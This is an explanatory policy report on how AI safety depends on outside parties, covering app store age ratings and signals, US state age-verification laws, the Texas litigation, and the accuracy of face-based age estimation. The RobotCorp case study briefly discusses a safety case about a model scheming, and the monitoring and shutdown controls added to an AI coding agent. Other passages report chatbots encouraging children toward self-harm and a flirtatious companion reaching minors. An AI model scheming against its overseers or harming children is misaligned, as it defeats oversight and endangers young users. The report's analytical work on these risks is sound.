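# When AI safety depends on infrastructure the developer does not control

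## What it means for AI safety to depend on someone else's system

An AI system has a third-party safety dependency when it is safe only if a component built or run by another organisation works as intended. The developer trains the AI model and sets its safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. The deployer, often the same company, puts the model into a product or uses it in its own work. The third party builds or runs the component that the other two rely on, with or without a contract with the developer.

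Suppose a chatbot app is meant to treat a 14-year-old differently from an adult, for example by refusing sexual role-play and suggesting a crisis line sooner. Someone, perhaps a parent setting up the phone, first has to enter the child's age correctly. The company behind the app store or operating system has to keep that record and send the app an age signal, a message giving the user's age bracket. The app maker has to request the signal, read it, and switch on the teenage settings. If the signal is missing or the user disputes it, an identity-check company may have to estimate the user's age from a selfie or read a passport. A cloud company has to run the model with the right settings attached. The developer's own work, making the model respond suitably under those settings, comes last. Even if that work is flawless, the 14-year-old can still get the adult chatbot because a grandparent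 set up the phone and entered their own birthday.

### Control, visibility, responsibility and assurance

"Who is in charge of the age check?" has no single answer here because it combines four questions. Control is about who can change the component, visibility is about who can see it working or failing, and responsibility is about who answers for the harm. Assurance is the evidence that justifies confidence that a safeguard works, rather than the safeguard itself, so the fourth question is who holds that evidence.

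In the chatbot example, the store company controls the age signal. The app maker receives the signal but can't tell whether it is right. The store company may not know either, since a child's account with an adult's birthday looks like any other adult's account. If the child comes to harm, the parents will probably turn first to the app maker, whose name is on the chatbot, even though it can't change the signal. If anyone has measured how often the signal is wrong, the app maker may never see the figures.

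Organisations sometimes separate the four deliberately. Under zero data retention, where nobody stores prompts and answers after the model has replied, the customer gains privacy and the developer loses visibility but keeps the same control over the model. Conversely, attestation can give a distant organisation some assurance about a machine it cannot change, through a cryptographically signed statement from hardware or software about what it is and what it is running.

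*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. It gives three reasons why the user at the end of the supply chain may not learn of a risk. A supplier may withhold what it knows, most likely for commercial confidentiality, or may not realise it has created a risk. The risk may also come from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, and appear only in use. Disclosure rules could help with the first problem but not the last, because nobody has the information to disclose.

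### Contracts, gatekeepers and strangers

A developer's options for dealing with a weak component depend a good deal on its relationship with whoever runs the component. A chatbot company that buys age checks under contract can ask for error rates, audits and the right to end the contract, though it may need to be a large customer to get them. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Plexal and GCSCC, 2026) reports that 28% of its survey respondents had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems, but that is only about five people, as the survey had 18 respondents from 13 organisations.

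A developer has less room to negotiate with a gatekeeper. An app maker that wants a place in an app store has to accept the store's rating system and age brackets. In other cases, the developer has no relationship with the company it depends on. A developer worried that its model could help someone make a dangerous virus relies partly on DNA suppliers to refuse that person's order, but it may never have contacted one. It can't switch suppliers, because it isn't the customer.

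### Safety cases and what they take for granted

Engineers can already record what a system relies on in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that the system is safe enough for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The car and healthcare industries adopted them later, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

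Every safety case presents arguments and evidence about what lies inside a boundary and relies on assumptions about what lies outside it. This works tolerably well for a nuclear reactor. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that the traditional practice needs well-specified boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes, whereas an AI system's risks change with fine-tuning, the software around the model and the setting in which people use it. As a result, much of what makes the system safe or unsafe can end up being assumed rather than supported by evidence.

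*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a fictional company, RobotCorp, to explore what this dependence means for a customer. RobotCorp's robots share a workspace with people, and its chief executive wants an AI coding agent to write product code. The agent runs on Gemini 2.5, an older Google model chosen because Google DeepMind had published a safety case for it. In the safety case, Google DeepMind argued that the model was not capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

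RobotCorp could not use the developer's safety case because it covered deployment inside Google and relied on Google's oversight, which RobotCorp did not have. Barrett and colleagues write, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". They conclude that an argument presented as being about what the model cannot do was partly about the people and systems watching it. The thresholds also differed. Barrett and colleagues took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted losses below $10 million. The case also had objections that neither its authors nor its reviewers had resolved.

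The team restricted the agent to product development, added monitoring and a way to shut it down, and changed the robots to better withstand bad code. Even with these changes, they narrowed the decision from "deploy" to "keep investing in controls and evidence". This was a 12-week role-play and nobody tested the new controls, so it doesn't show how often real customers reuse a safety argument that doesn't fit them. Barrett had also led an earlier critical review of the same safety case. But the mismatch in assumptions is clear from the text alone.

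### Parts certified for assumed conditions of use

The car industry has a routine for handling this dependence. A company designing a safety chip often doesn't know which car it will go into. In ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, such a part is a "safety element out of context", and a clause in Part 10 covers it (ISO, 2012).

The supplier guesses what a car will need from the part, designs to that guess, and records it as a list of "assumptions of use". According to the glossary in Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, the system integrator, the company building the part into something larger, must then verify and fulfil every assumption. In Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*, Michael Frese of the chipmaker Renesas explained that carmakers or their main suppliers have to define the safety goals, because a component company doesn't have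 the full system requirements. Renesas designs around certain use cases and confirms them with those customers at the start of development. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends checking both whether the manufacturer has thought through the setting in which people will use the machine and whether the supplier has thought through how its component fits in.

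For the chatbot, a developer's list might include the conditions that the app passes a correct age bracket with every conversation, that the deployer doesn't override the teenage settings, and that a person reviews flagged chats within a day. The deployer could check each condition, or would at least discover that it couldn't. Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply each model with a list of conditions like these, a list of its known failure modes, and test results tied to an identified version. They report that developers of the most advanced models do not currently offer customers such component safety cases.

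Feakins and colleagues would probably object to some of this, because they oppose dividing AI safety cases into pieces, such as a separate case for pretraining. They argue that the steps of development affect one another and that a safety case is supposed to examine the whole. That's a fair concern about developers, but a deployer could never examine the whole anyway. For a deployer, a component case with its conditions honestly stated seems much better than what it gets now.

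The comparison with cars fails in other respects. A developer can update a hosted model at any time, whereas a chip does not usually change after the carmaker has checked it. RobotCorp's plan required fresh validation before a new model version could merge code. A harder problem is that the routine needs a supplier who knows the part is used for safety. An app store that sends age brackets to thousands of apps may not have designed them for a companion chatbot, and a DNA supplier has no reason to write assumptions of use for a language model.

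### The accountability horizon

Even a deployer determined to check every assumption can see only part of its supply chain. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which an actor cannot see. An organisation generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those partners deal with, but it may have no means of finding out who is further along the chain. If the chatbot's identity-check company sends selfies to another firm for analysis, and that firm rents its model from yet another company, the developer is unlikely to know that the last company exists.

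The company that makes a model knows how it trained and tested the model, but not the many ways its customers will use it. The customers know how they use the model but usually can't inspect it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody has enough knowledge of, or control over, both production and deployment to assess the risks reliably. This is a serious problem for any rule that requires a single responsible company to do a risk assessment.

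System prompts, the standing instructions that companies place ahead of a user's message, are a small, concrete example. *Position is Power* (2025) describes how each organisation in the chain can add instructions that change the model's behaviour, but can see only its own. A deployer could write "treat this user as a child" without knowing what the other instructions are. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, describe a case in which the deployer may not know that AI is involved, because a software update adds an AI-enhanced predictive keyboard to a tablet that clinicians use for patient records. They contrast this with processed food, where manufacturers record the batch numbers of their ingredients so that every company that bought a contaminated batch can recall its products.

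Cobbe and colleagues base their argument on how these services are structured, and did not measure how much of the supply chain anyone can see. The nearest thing to a measurement is the small British survey by Plexal and GCSCC, in which 78% of participants had limited or partial visibility of their own AI supply chain. One remedy Cobbe and colleagues discuss is the know-your-customer check, in which a provider establishes who a customer is before serving them, but they say it extends visibility by only a step or two along the chain.

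### What a map of the supply chain can show

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) was a larger attempt to see the chain from outside. The researchers started with 36 large model providers and ran Google searches on each, month by month from November 2022, for words such as "partnership", "agreement", "investment" and "licensing". They collected more than 13,000 public documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. They then ran a language model over each document twice to extract pairs of organisations and the kind of tie between them. After filtering, the map had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. The researchers reviewed 50 of the extracted relationships by hand. Of these, 45 were right in every field, one had the wrong status, and they could not verify the other four.

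The concentration measures use only established ties between companies, and each company's share is based on how many ties it has. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when all shares are equal, to 1, when one company has everything. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares, and 1/HHI is the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same HHI.

| Part of the network | Companies | Share held by top 10% | Gini | 1/HHI |
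|---|---|---|---|---|
| All company ties | 3,677 | 80.0% | 0.835 | 51.0 |
| Computing power and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 0.881 | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 0.873 | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 0.764 | 38.2 |

The 740 companies in computing and hardware are about as concentrated as 18 equal ones would be. Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most ties overall. The safety worry is common-cause failure, where one fault defeats several safeguards that people had counted as separate. If a chatbot, its misuse monitor and its age checker all run in the same cloud, one outage can take down all three.

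These figures count publicly reported ties, which is different from market share, and searches that begin with famous companies will find a lot of famous companies. Cen and colleagues also say that concentration is rising, and here their own numbers disagree. The Gini and the top tenth's share did drift upwards after an early dip. But 1/HHI rose too, and a higher 1/HHI means less concentration. (An influx of tiny newcomers can push up the first two even while the leaders lose ground.)

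The search terms matter more than any of this for third-party safety dependencies. A search for deals would mostly miss an age signal that every app receives on the same terms, and it would barely pick up a DNA supplier that has never signed anything with an AI company.

### Failing open and failing closed

An outside check will eventually be unavailable, and a system that relies on it can then either fail closed, which means refusing service, or fail open, which means continuing without the check. For example, if the age signal goes down, a chatbot that fails closed locks out every adult whose age it can't confirm, while one that fails open gives the adult version to any 14-year-old who logs in.

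The app maker usually chooses what happens when the age signal fails, even though it has no control over the outage. The incentives favor failing open, which means giving everyone the adult version, because locked-out adults complain within minutes and a child who got the adult version may never be noticed. Failing open also gives people a reason to block the signal, since that gets them the same access as passing the check. A compromise is to give everyone of unknown age the teenage version until the signal returns. That is milder than a lockout, but the app maker has to decide what counts as unknown. An empty reply could mean an outage, an old phone, or a user who declined to share their age.

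Neither setting helps when the check runs but gives the wrong answer. The phone set up with the grandparent's birthday promptly sends a well-formed signal that its user is an adult, so the app has no sign that anything is wrong. To catch such errors, someone has to be able to see them and have a way to report them to whoever can fix them.

How hard that is depends on the relationship between the organisations, so this report examines six cases. They include checks that a company can buy, terms that a gatekeeper sets, and precautions taken by firms with no tie to any AI developer. The harms range from an unsuitable conversation with a teenager to a biological weapon, so a failure rate that might be tolerable in one case would be alarming in another.

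## App store age ratings and age signals

A chatbot app on a phone relies on the app store for two separate things. The age rating describes the app and is the same for every user, while the age signal describes the user. They go wrong in different ways because different people supply the facts. The app maker answers the questions that produce the rating, and whoever set up the phone entered the birthday behind the signal. (Apple and the state laws call the app maker the "developer", even when it rents its model from someone else.)

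### How a chatbot gets its rating

Apple calculates an app's age rating from the app maker's own answers to a questionnaire about which kinds of content the app contains and whether each is infrequent or frequent. Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* lists the result of each answer. For example, infrequent sexual content means a rating of at least 13+, and frequent sexual content means 18+. Graphic sexual content makes an app "unrated", and Apple won't publish it. An app maker can choose a higher rating than the calculated one, according to Apple's *Design safe and age‑appropriate experiences for your apps and games*. Google Play also uses a questionnaire, which the International Age Rating Coalition runs.

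The rating appears on the app's page in the store, and parental controls on a child's phone use it. A parent can block apps rated above 13+, or turn on Ask to Buy, which sends the parent a request whenever the child wants to download an app. On a phone without parental controls, the rating is mostly advisory.

The questionnaire suits games better than chatbots. It has no specific entry for AI chatbots, and its "Messaging and Chat" entry covers users talking to one another. Apple instead told app makers to count "AI assistants and chatbot functionality" when they judge how often sensitive content appears, 9to5Mac reported. A game designer can count the violent scenes in a game, but a chatbot might turn sexual in only one conversation in a thousand and still do it every night with the same 14-year-old. Medical information is also hard to rate, because infrequent means 13+ and frequent means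 16+, while the amount a general assistant gives depends on what its users ask.

An honest answer on an age-rating questionnaire can also become outdated, because the developer can replace the model on its servers without changing the app on the phone. Apple prohibits developers from adding functions that weren't in the version it reviewed, and it can remove apps that break this rule. But a model becoming more willing to flirt doesn't clearly count as a new function.

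### Grok's companions and the 12+ rating

On 14 July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added animated companions to its Grok app. One, an anime character called Ani, flirted with users and undressed to lingerie as the relationship progressed. The App Store rated Grok 12+. Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer pointed out the mismatch within days, and Time reported that Ani was available even in the app's kids mode.

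Apple's rating scheme at the time allowed "infrequent or mild" sexual content at 12+ and required 17+ for anything frequent or intense. A companion built around flirting seems hard to fit within the 12+ rating. Outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI had answered the questionnaire wrongly or had answered it before the companions existed. Either way, parental controls set to 12+ would have let the app through.

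Later that month Apple replaced the 12+ and 17+ ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+. According to MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls App Store Age Ratings* (2025), it re-rated every existing app using the answers its maker had already given. A wrong answer would therefore have produced a wrong rating under the new scheme too. Apple also added new questions and warned app makers that it would block their updates after 31 January 2026 until they answered.

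No one knows how common such mismatches are. In the Texas litigation, two campaign groups, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Digital Childhood Institute, told an appeals court that chatbots had encouraged children towards self-harm, often in apps that stores present as safe for young teenagers. The judges cited this claim in a footnote but did not test it.

### Apple's declaration for romantic companions

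Since 16 November 2026, Apple's age-rating questionnaire has included an entry called "Dating and Relationships", which covers dating between real people and any virtual companion that engages a user in sexual or romantic content. Answering yes brings a minimum rating of 18+. Every app maker has until 12 January 2027 to answer, according to Apple's broader bulletin *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. Levytam (2026) reported the change on 3 November in *Apple to Require 18+ Ratings for Dating Apps and Romantic Virtual Companions*.

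The definition includes a persistent character or conversational companion, whether a writer scripted the exchanges or a model generated them. An app like Grok with Ani seems to fit it clearly. A general assistant that users can persuade to play a girlfriend is a harder case, because it may have no persistent character until the user invents one. A companion that offers intense friendship but no romance gets its rating from the other questions.

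An app maker with a romantic companion can no longer use the lack of a question on the form as an excuse, but the declaration still depends on the app maker's word. Apple can impose a strong sanction by removing an app from the store. Apple says that in the previous year it kept out more than 150,000 apps with safety issues and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. These totals cover only what Apple caught, so they don't show how many wrongly rated chatbots got through, which an app maker or a parent would also want to know.

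### How an age signal reaches the app

A correct rating only helps with the decision to download. Adjusting the chatbot to the user takes an age signal.

On an iPhone, the age signal starts with the date of birth entered by whoever sets up the account. For a child, a parent creates a Child Account linked to their own. The app then requests the user's age range through the Declared Age Range API. In most regions, the parent chooses whether to share it by selecting Always, Ask First or Never. If the parent allows it, the app receives only the range, not the birth date. The app maker must then pass the range to whatever controls the model's behaviour, and the store has no obvious way to check whether this works.

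Where the law requires it, Apple also sends an age category and the method used to establish it, such as a credit card or government ID. This gives the app maker a little assurance, since it can at least distinguish a document check from a typed birthday. (A credit card mostly shows that an adult owns a credit card.)

Elsewhere, a parent who chooses "Never" to protect their child's privacy can leave a chatbot with less information about the child than a careless parent would.

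Google's version, the Play Age Signals API, returns an age range and whether Google has verified the user or a parent supervises the account. Google offers it only where the law requires such signals. Google switched off live responses when a judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, according to Hales's *App Store Accountability Act Comparison Chart*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. An app maker that had built its teenage mode on this signal would have lost the signal because of a court case it wasn't part of.

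### Two kinds of state law

American states have taken two approaches. Texas, Utah, Louisiana and Alabama put the main duty on app stores, which must verify ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. California and Colorado put it on operating system providers, which must ask for the user's age at account set-up and pass it on. Illinois has adopted similar requirements, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy (2026).

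| State | Who establishes age | Is a stated age enough? | Must a parent approve downloads? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | App store | No | Yes | 28 May 2026, while an appeal continues |
| Alabama | App store | Broadly as in Utah | Yes | 1 January 2027 |
| Utah | App store | For a minor, if a parent vouches | Yes | 6 May 2027 |
| Louisiana | App store | For a minor, if a parent vouches | Yes | 1 July 2027 |
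| California | Operating-system provider | Yes | No | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado | Operating-system provider | Yes | No | 1 July 2028 |

As signed in October 2025, California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) gives providers until 1 July 2027 to ask for users' ages on devices already in use. Colorado's equivalent deadline is 1 January 2029. Some general sections of Utah's law took effect in May 2026, but the duties on stores and app makers, and the means of enforcing them, do not take effect until May 2027.

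The requirement to "verify" age is looser than it might sound. Texas requires "commercially reasonable" methods, and Utah and Louisiana require commercially available methods "reasonably designed to ensure accuracy". Hales notes that neither Utah nor Louisiana defines accuracy or lets a regulator define it. Both states let a parent vouch for a minor's age, alongside other account information. Neither offers adults the same shortcut, because a child gains nothing by admitting to being 12, so any real check has to fall on people who say they are adults, which is most of the population.

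Texas has the strictest rules on parental consent. The app store must verify that the adult giving consent has legal authority to make decisions for the child, which could be hard to establish for a stepfather or a grandmother. The store also can't accept a single consent for many downloads.

### What the app maker must do, and what it then knows

All four states with app store laws require app makers to get the user's age category from the store and check whether a parent has consented. Texas also requires an age rating for every app and in-app purchase, along with a statement of the content that led to the rating. Utah's law states explicitly that no one has to create a rating system.

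Utah and Louisiana require an app maker to set its safety defaults using the lowest age category that its information supports. If the store reports that a user is an adult but the user gave the app a birthday that makes them 15, the teenage defaults apply. Texas has no such rule. Louisiana also lets an app maker rely on its own information when it actually knows that information to be more accurate than the store's age signal.

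California's law is the most explicit about what an app maker is deemed to know. An app maker must request the age signal when a user downloads and launches the app. Once it receives the signal, the law deems it to have actual knowledge of the user's age range across every platform and point of access for that app, even if it ignores the signal. It must treat the signal as the primary indicator of age unless it has clear and convincing information to the contrary. The federal children's privacy law, COPPA, applies to general-audience services when they actually know that a user is under 13, so an app maker that receives the signal can no longer avoid COPPA by not knowing a user's age.

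Hales lists no matching clause for the app store laws, but even without one, a company that has received an "under 13" signal would struggle to claim it did not know the user's age range.

Each law also protects someone who relies on another's information in good faith, but the states differ widely in whom they protect. Utah protects app makers that relied on the store's age data and otherwise complied, but it gives stores no equivalent protection. California does roughly the reverse, exempting operating-system providers and stores from liability for a wrong signal if they make a good-faith effort. Louisiana protects both stores that can show good-faith efforts and app makers that can show they complied with their duties.

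The Texas act protects app makers that rely on the store for a user's age, and stores that rely on the app maker for the rating. Suppose a store gets a 13-year-old's age wrong and an app maker gives a companion chatbot too low an age rating, though both followed industry standards. The child gets an adult chatbot, and possibly neither company is liable under the act. Other kinds of lawsuit remain possible, but the act gives both companies more reason to follow the usual procedure than to find out whether it works.

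App store laws may also fail to cover model updates. Texas requires notice to the store and new parental consent after a "significant change", which includes a material change to the app's functionality or user experience. A new model could easily cause such a change. However, the appeals court described the duty as covering changes to an app's terms of service or privacy policy, and Utah and Louisiana write that limit into their definitions. On that reading, a company could switch to a much more permissive model without notifying parents, as long as its terms and privacy policy stayed the same.

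### The Texas litigation

Texas's law, Senate Bill 2420, was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, sued on 16 October 2025, and a student group sued separately. On 23 December, Judge Robert Pitman blocked the law because it probably violated the First Amendment, according to The National Law Review. He compared the law to requiring every bookstore to check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's consent before a teenager could enter.

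The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, let the law take effect on 28 May 2026 and gave its reasons on 4 June in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). The court reasoned that downloading an app is a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because the user provides data in exchange. Rules about such transactions face a less demanding constitutional test than rules about the content of speech. Texas therefore needed only a "reasonable fit" between its methods and its aim of protecting children, and the court thought it probably had one. The court was predicting the outcome of the appeal. One of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, agreed to the order without joining the reasoning.

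The trade group then asked the Supreme Court to step in, and on 6 July the justices declined without comment (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). At the Fifth Circuit's hearing on 4 August, the Texas solicitor general argued that an app store is more like a shopping mall than a bookstore. He asked the court to return the case to Judge Pitman with instructions to treat the law as content-neutral (Sellers, 2026, *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*). Swift (2026) reported in *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law* that the panel seemed to be considering sending the case back to the lower court.

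The June order keeps the law in force until the panel rules. That ruling would concern only the temporary injunction, and the trade group CCIA expects the full case to take months or years. In the meantime, app makers have to build for Texas knowing that the age signal could disappear again.

### Who should do the checking

Meta and several other app makers want app stores to check users' ages. In March 2025, Meta, X and Snap jointly welcomed Utah's law, arguing that parents want one place to verify a child's age and approve apps. Google objected that under the Utah approach, a vast number of app makers would learn which of their users are children, whether or not they needed to know. Google later backed California's bill.

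According to Sellers, Apple doesn't want to be legally responsible for verifying ages, obtaining consent or making app makers follow the rules, or to collect the documents this would require. Tim Cook, then its chief executive, urged lawmakers to have parents provide a child's age when they create the account. California adopted a similar approach.

The app makers have a good point about cost. If a teenager uses six chatbots, one check at the store is cheaper than six checks by the apps, and a small app maker may not be able to afford its own. The Fifth Circuit called the burden of the Texas law minimal because it asks only for commercially reasonable methods. That conclusion seems hasty, because the store has to establish legal authority over each child and parents have to approve each download and purchase. Meta's preferred arrangement also moves a large part of the cost, and in Utah much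 of the legal risk, from companies like Meta to companies like Apple.

It is harder to say whether checks by the store or by each app better protect privacy. A single check by the store leaves identity documents with one company instead of six. But a store law applies to everyone who opens an account, including an adult who only wants a weather app, whereas a chatbot company could check only people who want adult features. California's law avoids identity documents by accepting whatever age the account holder enters, so a 14-year-old who sets up their own phone can enter any birthday. Google's objection also applies to some extent to the California law it supports, since the age signal goes to every app maker that requests it.

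Apple and Google mostly have the better argument about who knows the content. A store can find out once whether a user is 14, but it can't observe what a chatbot says to that user over the next six months. The app maker can observe at least some of it and can change the settings. An app maker that uses another company's model may understand the model poorly, but it still has much more access to the conversations than Apple does. Meta's argument is a good reason to have the store or operating system send an age signal, but it gives little reason to shift responsibility for what the chatbot then does away from the app maker.

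California's approach looks better for an ordinary assistant. It relies on an age signal that takes little effort to provide and is accurate when families set up the phone honestly, and it makes the app maker responsible for acting on that signal. The case for verifying that users are adults is stronger for a sexual companion, because mistaking a child for an adult does more harm there and fewer people have to go through the check.

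### A borrowed phone, then a browser

Suppose a 12-year-old in Texas picks up her mother's phone and opens a romantic companion app. The app maker answered Apple's questionnaire honestly, so the app is rated 18+. The rating doesn't block her, because her mother has no reason to put parental controls on her own phone. Ask to Buy doesn't send a request for approval either, because the account belongs to an adult.

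Verification does not help either, because the signal describes the account holder and doesn't show who is holding the phone. The mother showed government ID when she opened the account, and the store correctly recorded an adult. If she had opened it years ago, the store might never have checked, because the Texas duty arises when someone creates an account. The app requests the signal, receives "18 or over" with government ID as the method, and unlocks the adult companion. Every company has done what the law requires, and the strength of the ID check may even make the app maker more confident in the wrong answer.

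The remaining evidence is in the conversation, where the app maker could notice if the girl mentions her sixth-grade teacher. Once Utah's law applies there, an app maker will be able to ask the store for the age data again if it reasonably suspects that an account has changed hands. But the store would look up the same account and send the same answer. To learn anything new, the app maker would need its own check, such as estimating the user's age from a selfie.

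The mother then takes her phone back, and the girl opens the same chatbot's website on a laptop. A website has no App Store rating and needs no download, so a parent has nothing to approve. The store laws apply to apps, and the website receives no age signal from the store. If the girl signs in with her mother's account, the site will probably treat her as an adult again. If she opens a new account, she may only have to type a birthday. A parent could still block the site with Apple's Screen Time or a similar tool, if the laptop has one and the parent knows which site to block.

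California's rule would help if the girl had first used the app on her own phone, with her real age on the account. The company would then have received an "under 13" signal, and the law would deem it to know her age on the website too. To protect her there, the company would still have to recognise her, which is easy only if she signs in with the same account. Using a new email address would usually prevent that.

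## Identity and age checks by outside companies

An app maker that doubts an age signal, or never receives one, can ask the user for proof of age. AI companies mostly leave this check to specialists such as Persona and Yoti, which examine an identity document or the user's face and report the result. The same kind of check can establish who is asking a model for help with hacking tools. A related problem arises when an AI agent logs in to other services for its user, because those services have to work out whose permission it has.

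The AI company hires the vendor, so it can set limits on what data the vendor keeps, but it can't easily tell whether a particular identity or age check gave the right answer.

### When ChatGPT guesses that a user is under 18

In January 2026 OpenAI began using a model to guess which ChatGPT accounts belong to minors. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model considers how long the account has existed, when the user is active, how their usage changes over time and what age they gave. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a later OpenAI help page, also lists the general topics the user discusses. The prediction can override the birthday the user entered. When OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age, it applies the teenage version, which restricts sexual and violent role-play, among other things.

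An adult whom the model misclassifies as a minor can appeal to Persona, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age but never the images, which Persona deletes within seven days. If Persona's service goes down, the adult keeps a working account with teenage settings, so an outage inconveniences adults without exposing children.

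The weakness is that OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account after a successful check. If Persona wrongly passes a 16-year-old, or an adult verifies an account and then gives it to a child, OpenAI has switched off the system most likely to detect the error. It offers this partly as a privacy choice, for people who would rather show a document once than have a model keep guessing their age. That preference is reasonable, but the arrangement relies heavily on one selfie.

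Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude. It disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor, and Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* explains that the user can win the account back through Yoti. They can take a selfie, photograph an ID or share an "over 18" credential from Yoti's app. Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. A wrong guess costs an adult more here than at OpenAI, since they lose the whole account until they pass. (In some American states, Claude's phone app also blocks users whom the app store identifies as minors, according to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*.)

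Italy requires age checks by law, and OpenAI uses two vendors for them there. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, someone who misses the deadline can recover a deactivated account through the payments company Stripe. Stripe's check only restores access, so an adult who also wants the teenage restrictions removed has to verify again with Persona.

### How a document check and a face estimate work

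In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence. The vendor's software looks for damage or forgery and reads the date of birth. The user then takes a live selfie, and face-recognition software compares it with the photo on the document. Without that comparison, a child could pass by photographing a parent's licence. If the faces match and the user is old enough, the vendor reports a pass. Anthropic, which uses Persona for these checks, does not accept photocopies, screenshots or digital licences, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*.

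Estimating a person's age from their face requires no identity document. The vendor trains software on photographs of people whose ages it knows, and the software then estimates the age of a new face without identifying the person.

Because age estimates are often wrong by a few years, companies usually set a "challenge age" above the legal limit. With a limit of 18, a challenge age of 25 is common. Anyone estimated to be 25 or older passes, and everyone else has to prove their age another way. Raising the challenge age means fewer minors pass (false positives) but more adults fail to pass (false negatives). Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's help page gives the challenge age that the company's vendor uses.

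### What NIST measured

The best public measurements come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Vendors submit software, and NIST runs it on its own machines (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*). The test uses about eleven million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and police arrests, with ages from official records. The August 2025 edition covered 33 algorithms.

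On the visa photographs, the lowest average error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 2.6 years, which is still most of the gap between a 15-year-old and an adult. The average also doesn't show the errors that matter most here, which are large overestimates of teenagers' ages. To measure those, Hanaoka and colleagues report how many people of each age the software judged to be at least 25. The figures below come from the immigration-office photographs and give equal weight to both sexes and six regions of birth.

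| Algorithm | Age 14 | Age 16 | Age 17 | Age 18 | Age 19 | Age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (002) | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| Regula (000) | 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 4.0% | 7.6% | 12.0% |
| Yoti (003) | 1.0% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 8.7% | 15.9% | 24.2% |
| Jumio (000) | 3.7% | 7.9% | 11.5% | 14.7% | 21.9% | 30.3% |
| Hangzhou AIlu (001) | 24.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 59.0% | 66.3% | 71.7% |

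These are prototypes, so Yoti's commercial product may do better or worse than its entry. Persona, the vendor that OpenAI uses, had not submitted an algorithm by that edition, so it has no score.

Yoti had entered a newer version of its software by January 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. In the 15 May 2026 update, an algorithm from Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate at a challenge age of 25, at 1.7%, and both average errors and gaps between groups were shrinking among the newest entries. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* gives these results but doesn't break them down by year of age, so a worked example has to use the August 2025 numbers.

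### A million users near the age limit

Suppose a million users each take a selfie, with 250,000 users at each age from 16 to 19. With a challenge age of 25, the Yoti prototype would pass 9,750 of the 16-year-olds (3.9%) and 16,750 of the 17-year-olds (6.7%), or 26,500 minors in total. It would also pass 61,500 of the 500,000 adults and turn away the other 438,500.

| Algorithm and challenge age | Minors who pass, of 500,000 | Adults turned away, of 500,000 |
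|---|---|---|
| Yoti (003), 25 | 26,500 | 438,500 |
| Yoti (003), 28 | 7,500 | 482,250 |
| Idemia (002), 25 | 6,750 | 478,250 |

Yoti's results at a challenge age of 28 look much like Idemia's at 25. So much of the difference between the two at 25 seems to come from Idemia estimating lower ages, which a buyer comparing headline error rates could easily miss.

No challenge age separates 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds, because their faces look too similar. To hold the pass rate for 17-year-olds to about 1%, the Yoti prototype would need a challenge age of 30, and at that setting only about 1% of 18-year-olds would pass. People near the age limit therefore have to show a document, and the selfie mainly spares people in their thirties and older from having to show one.

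The million users are a hard case. Across adults aged 18 to 71, weighted equally, the same prototype turned away 9.2% at a challenge age of 25. But OpenAI sends people to Persona after a model has picked them out for behaving like teenagers, so they aren't a cross-section of adults either.

### Girls, webcams and second attempts

The Yoti prototype classified 12% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia as 25 or over, compared with 2% of boys from the same region. The figures were 11% and 1.2% for East Africa, and 5% and 0.6% for Eastern Europe. Some of these figures come from small samples, but most of the algorithms had higher false positive rates for girls. These errors let more girls than boys through to the adult version, which is a serious flaw in a safeguard for a sexual companion app.

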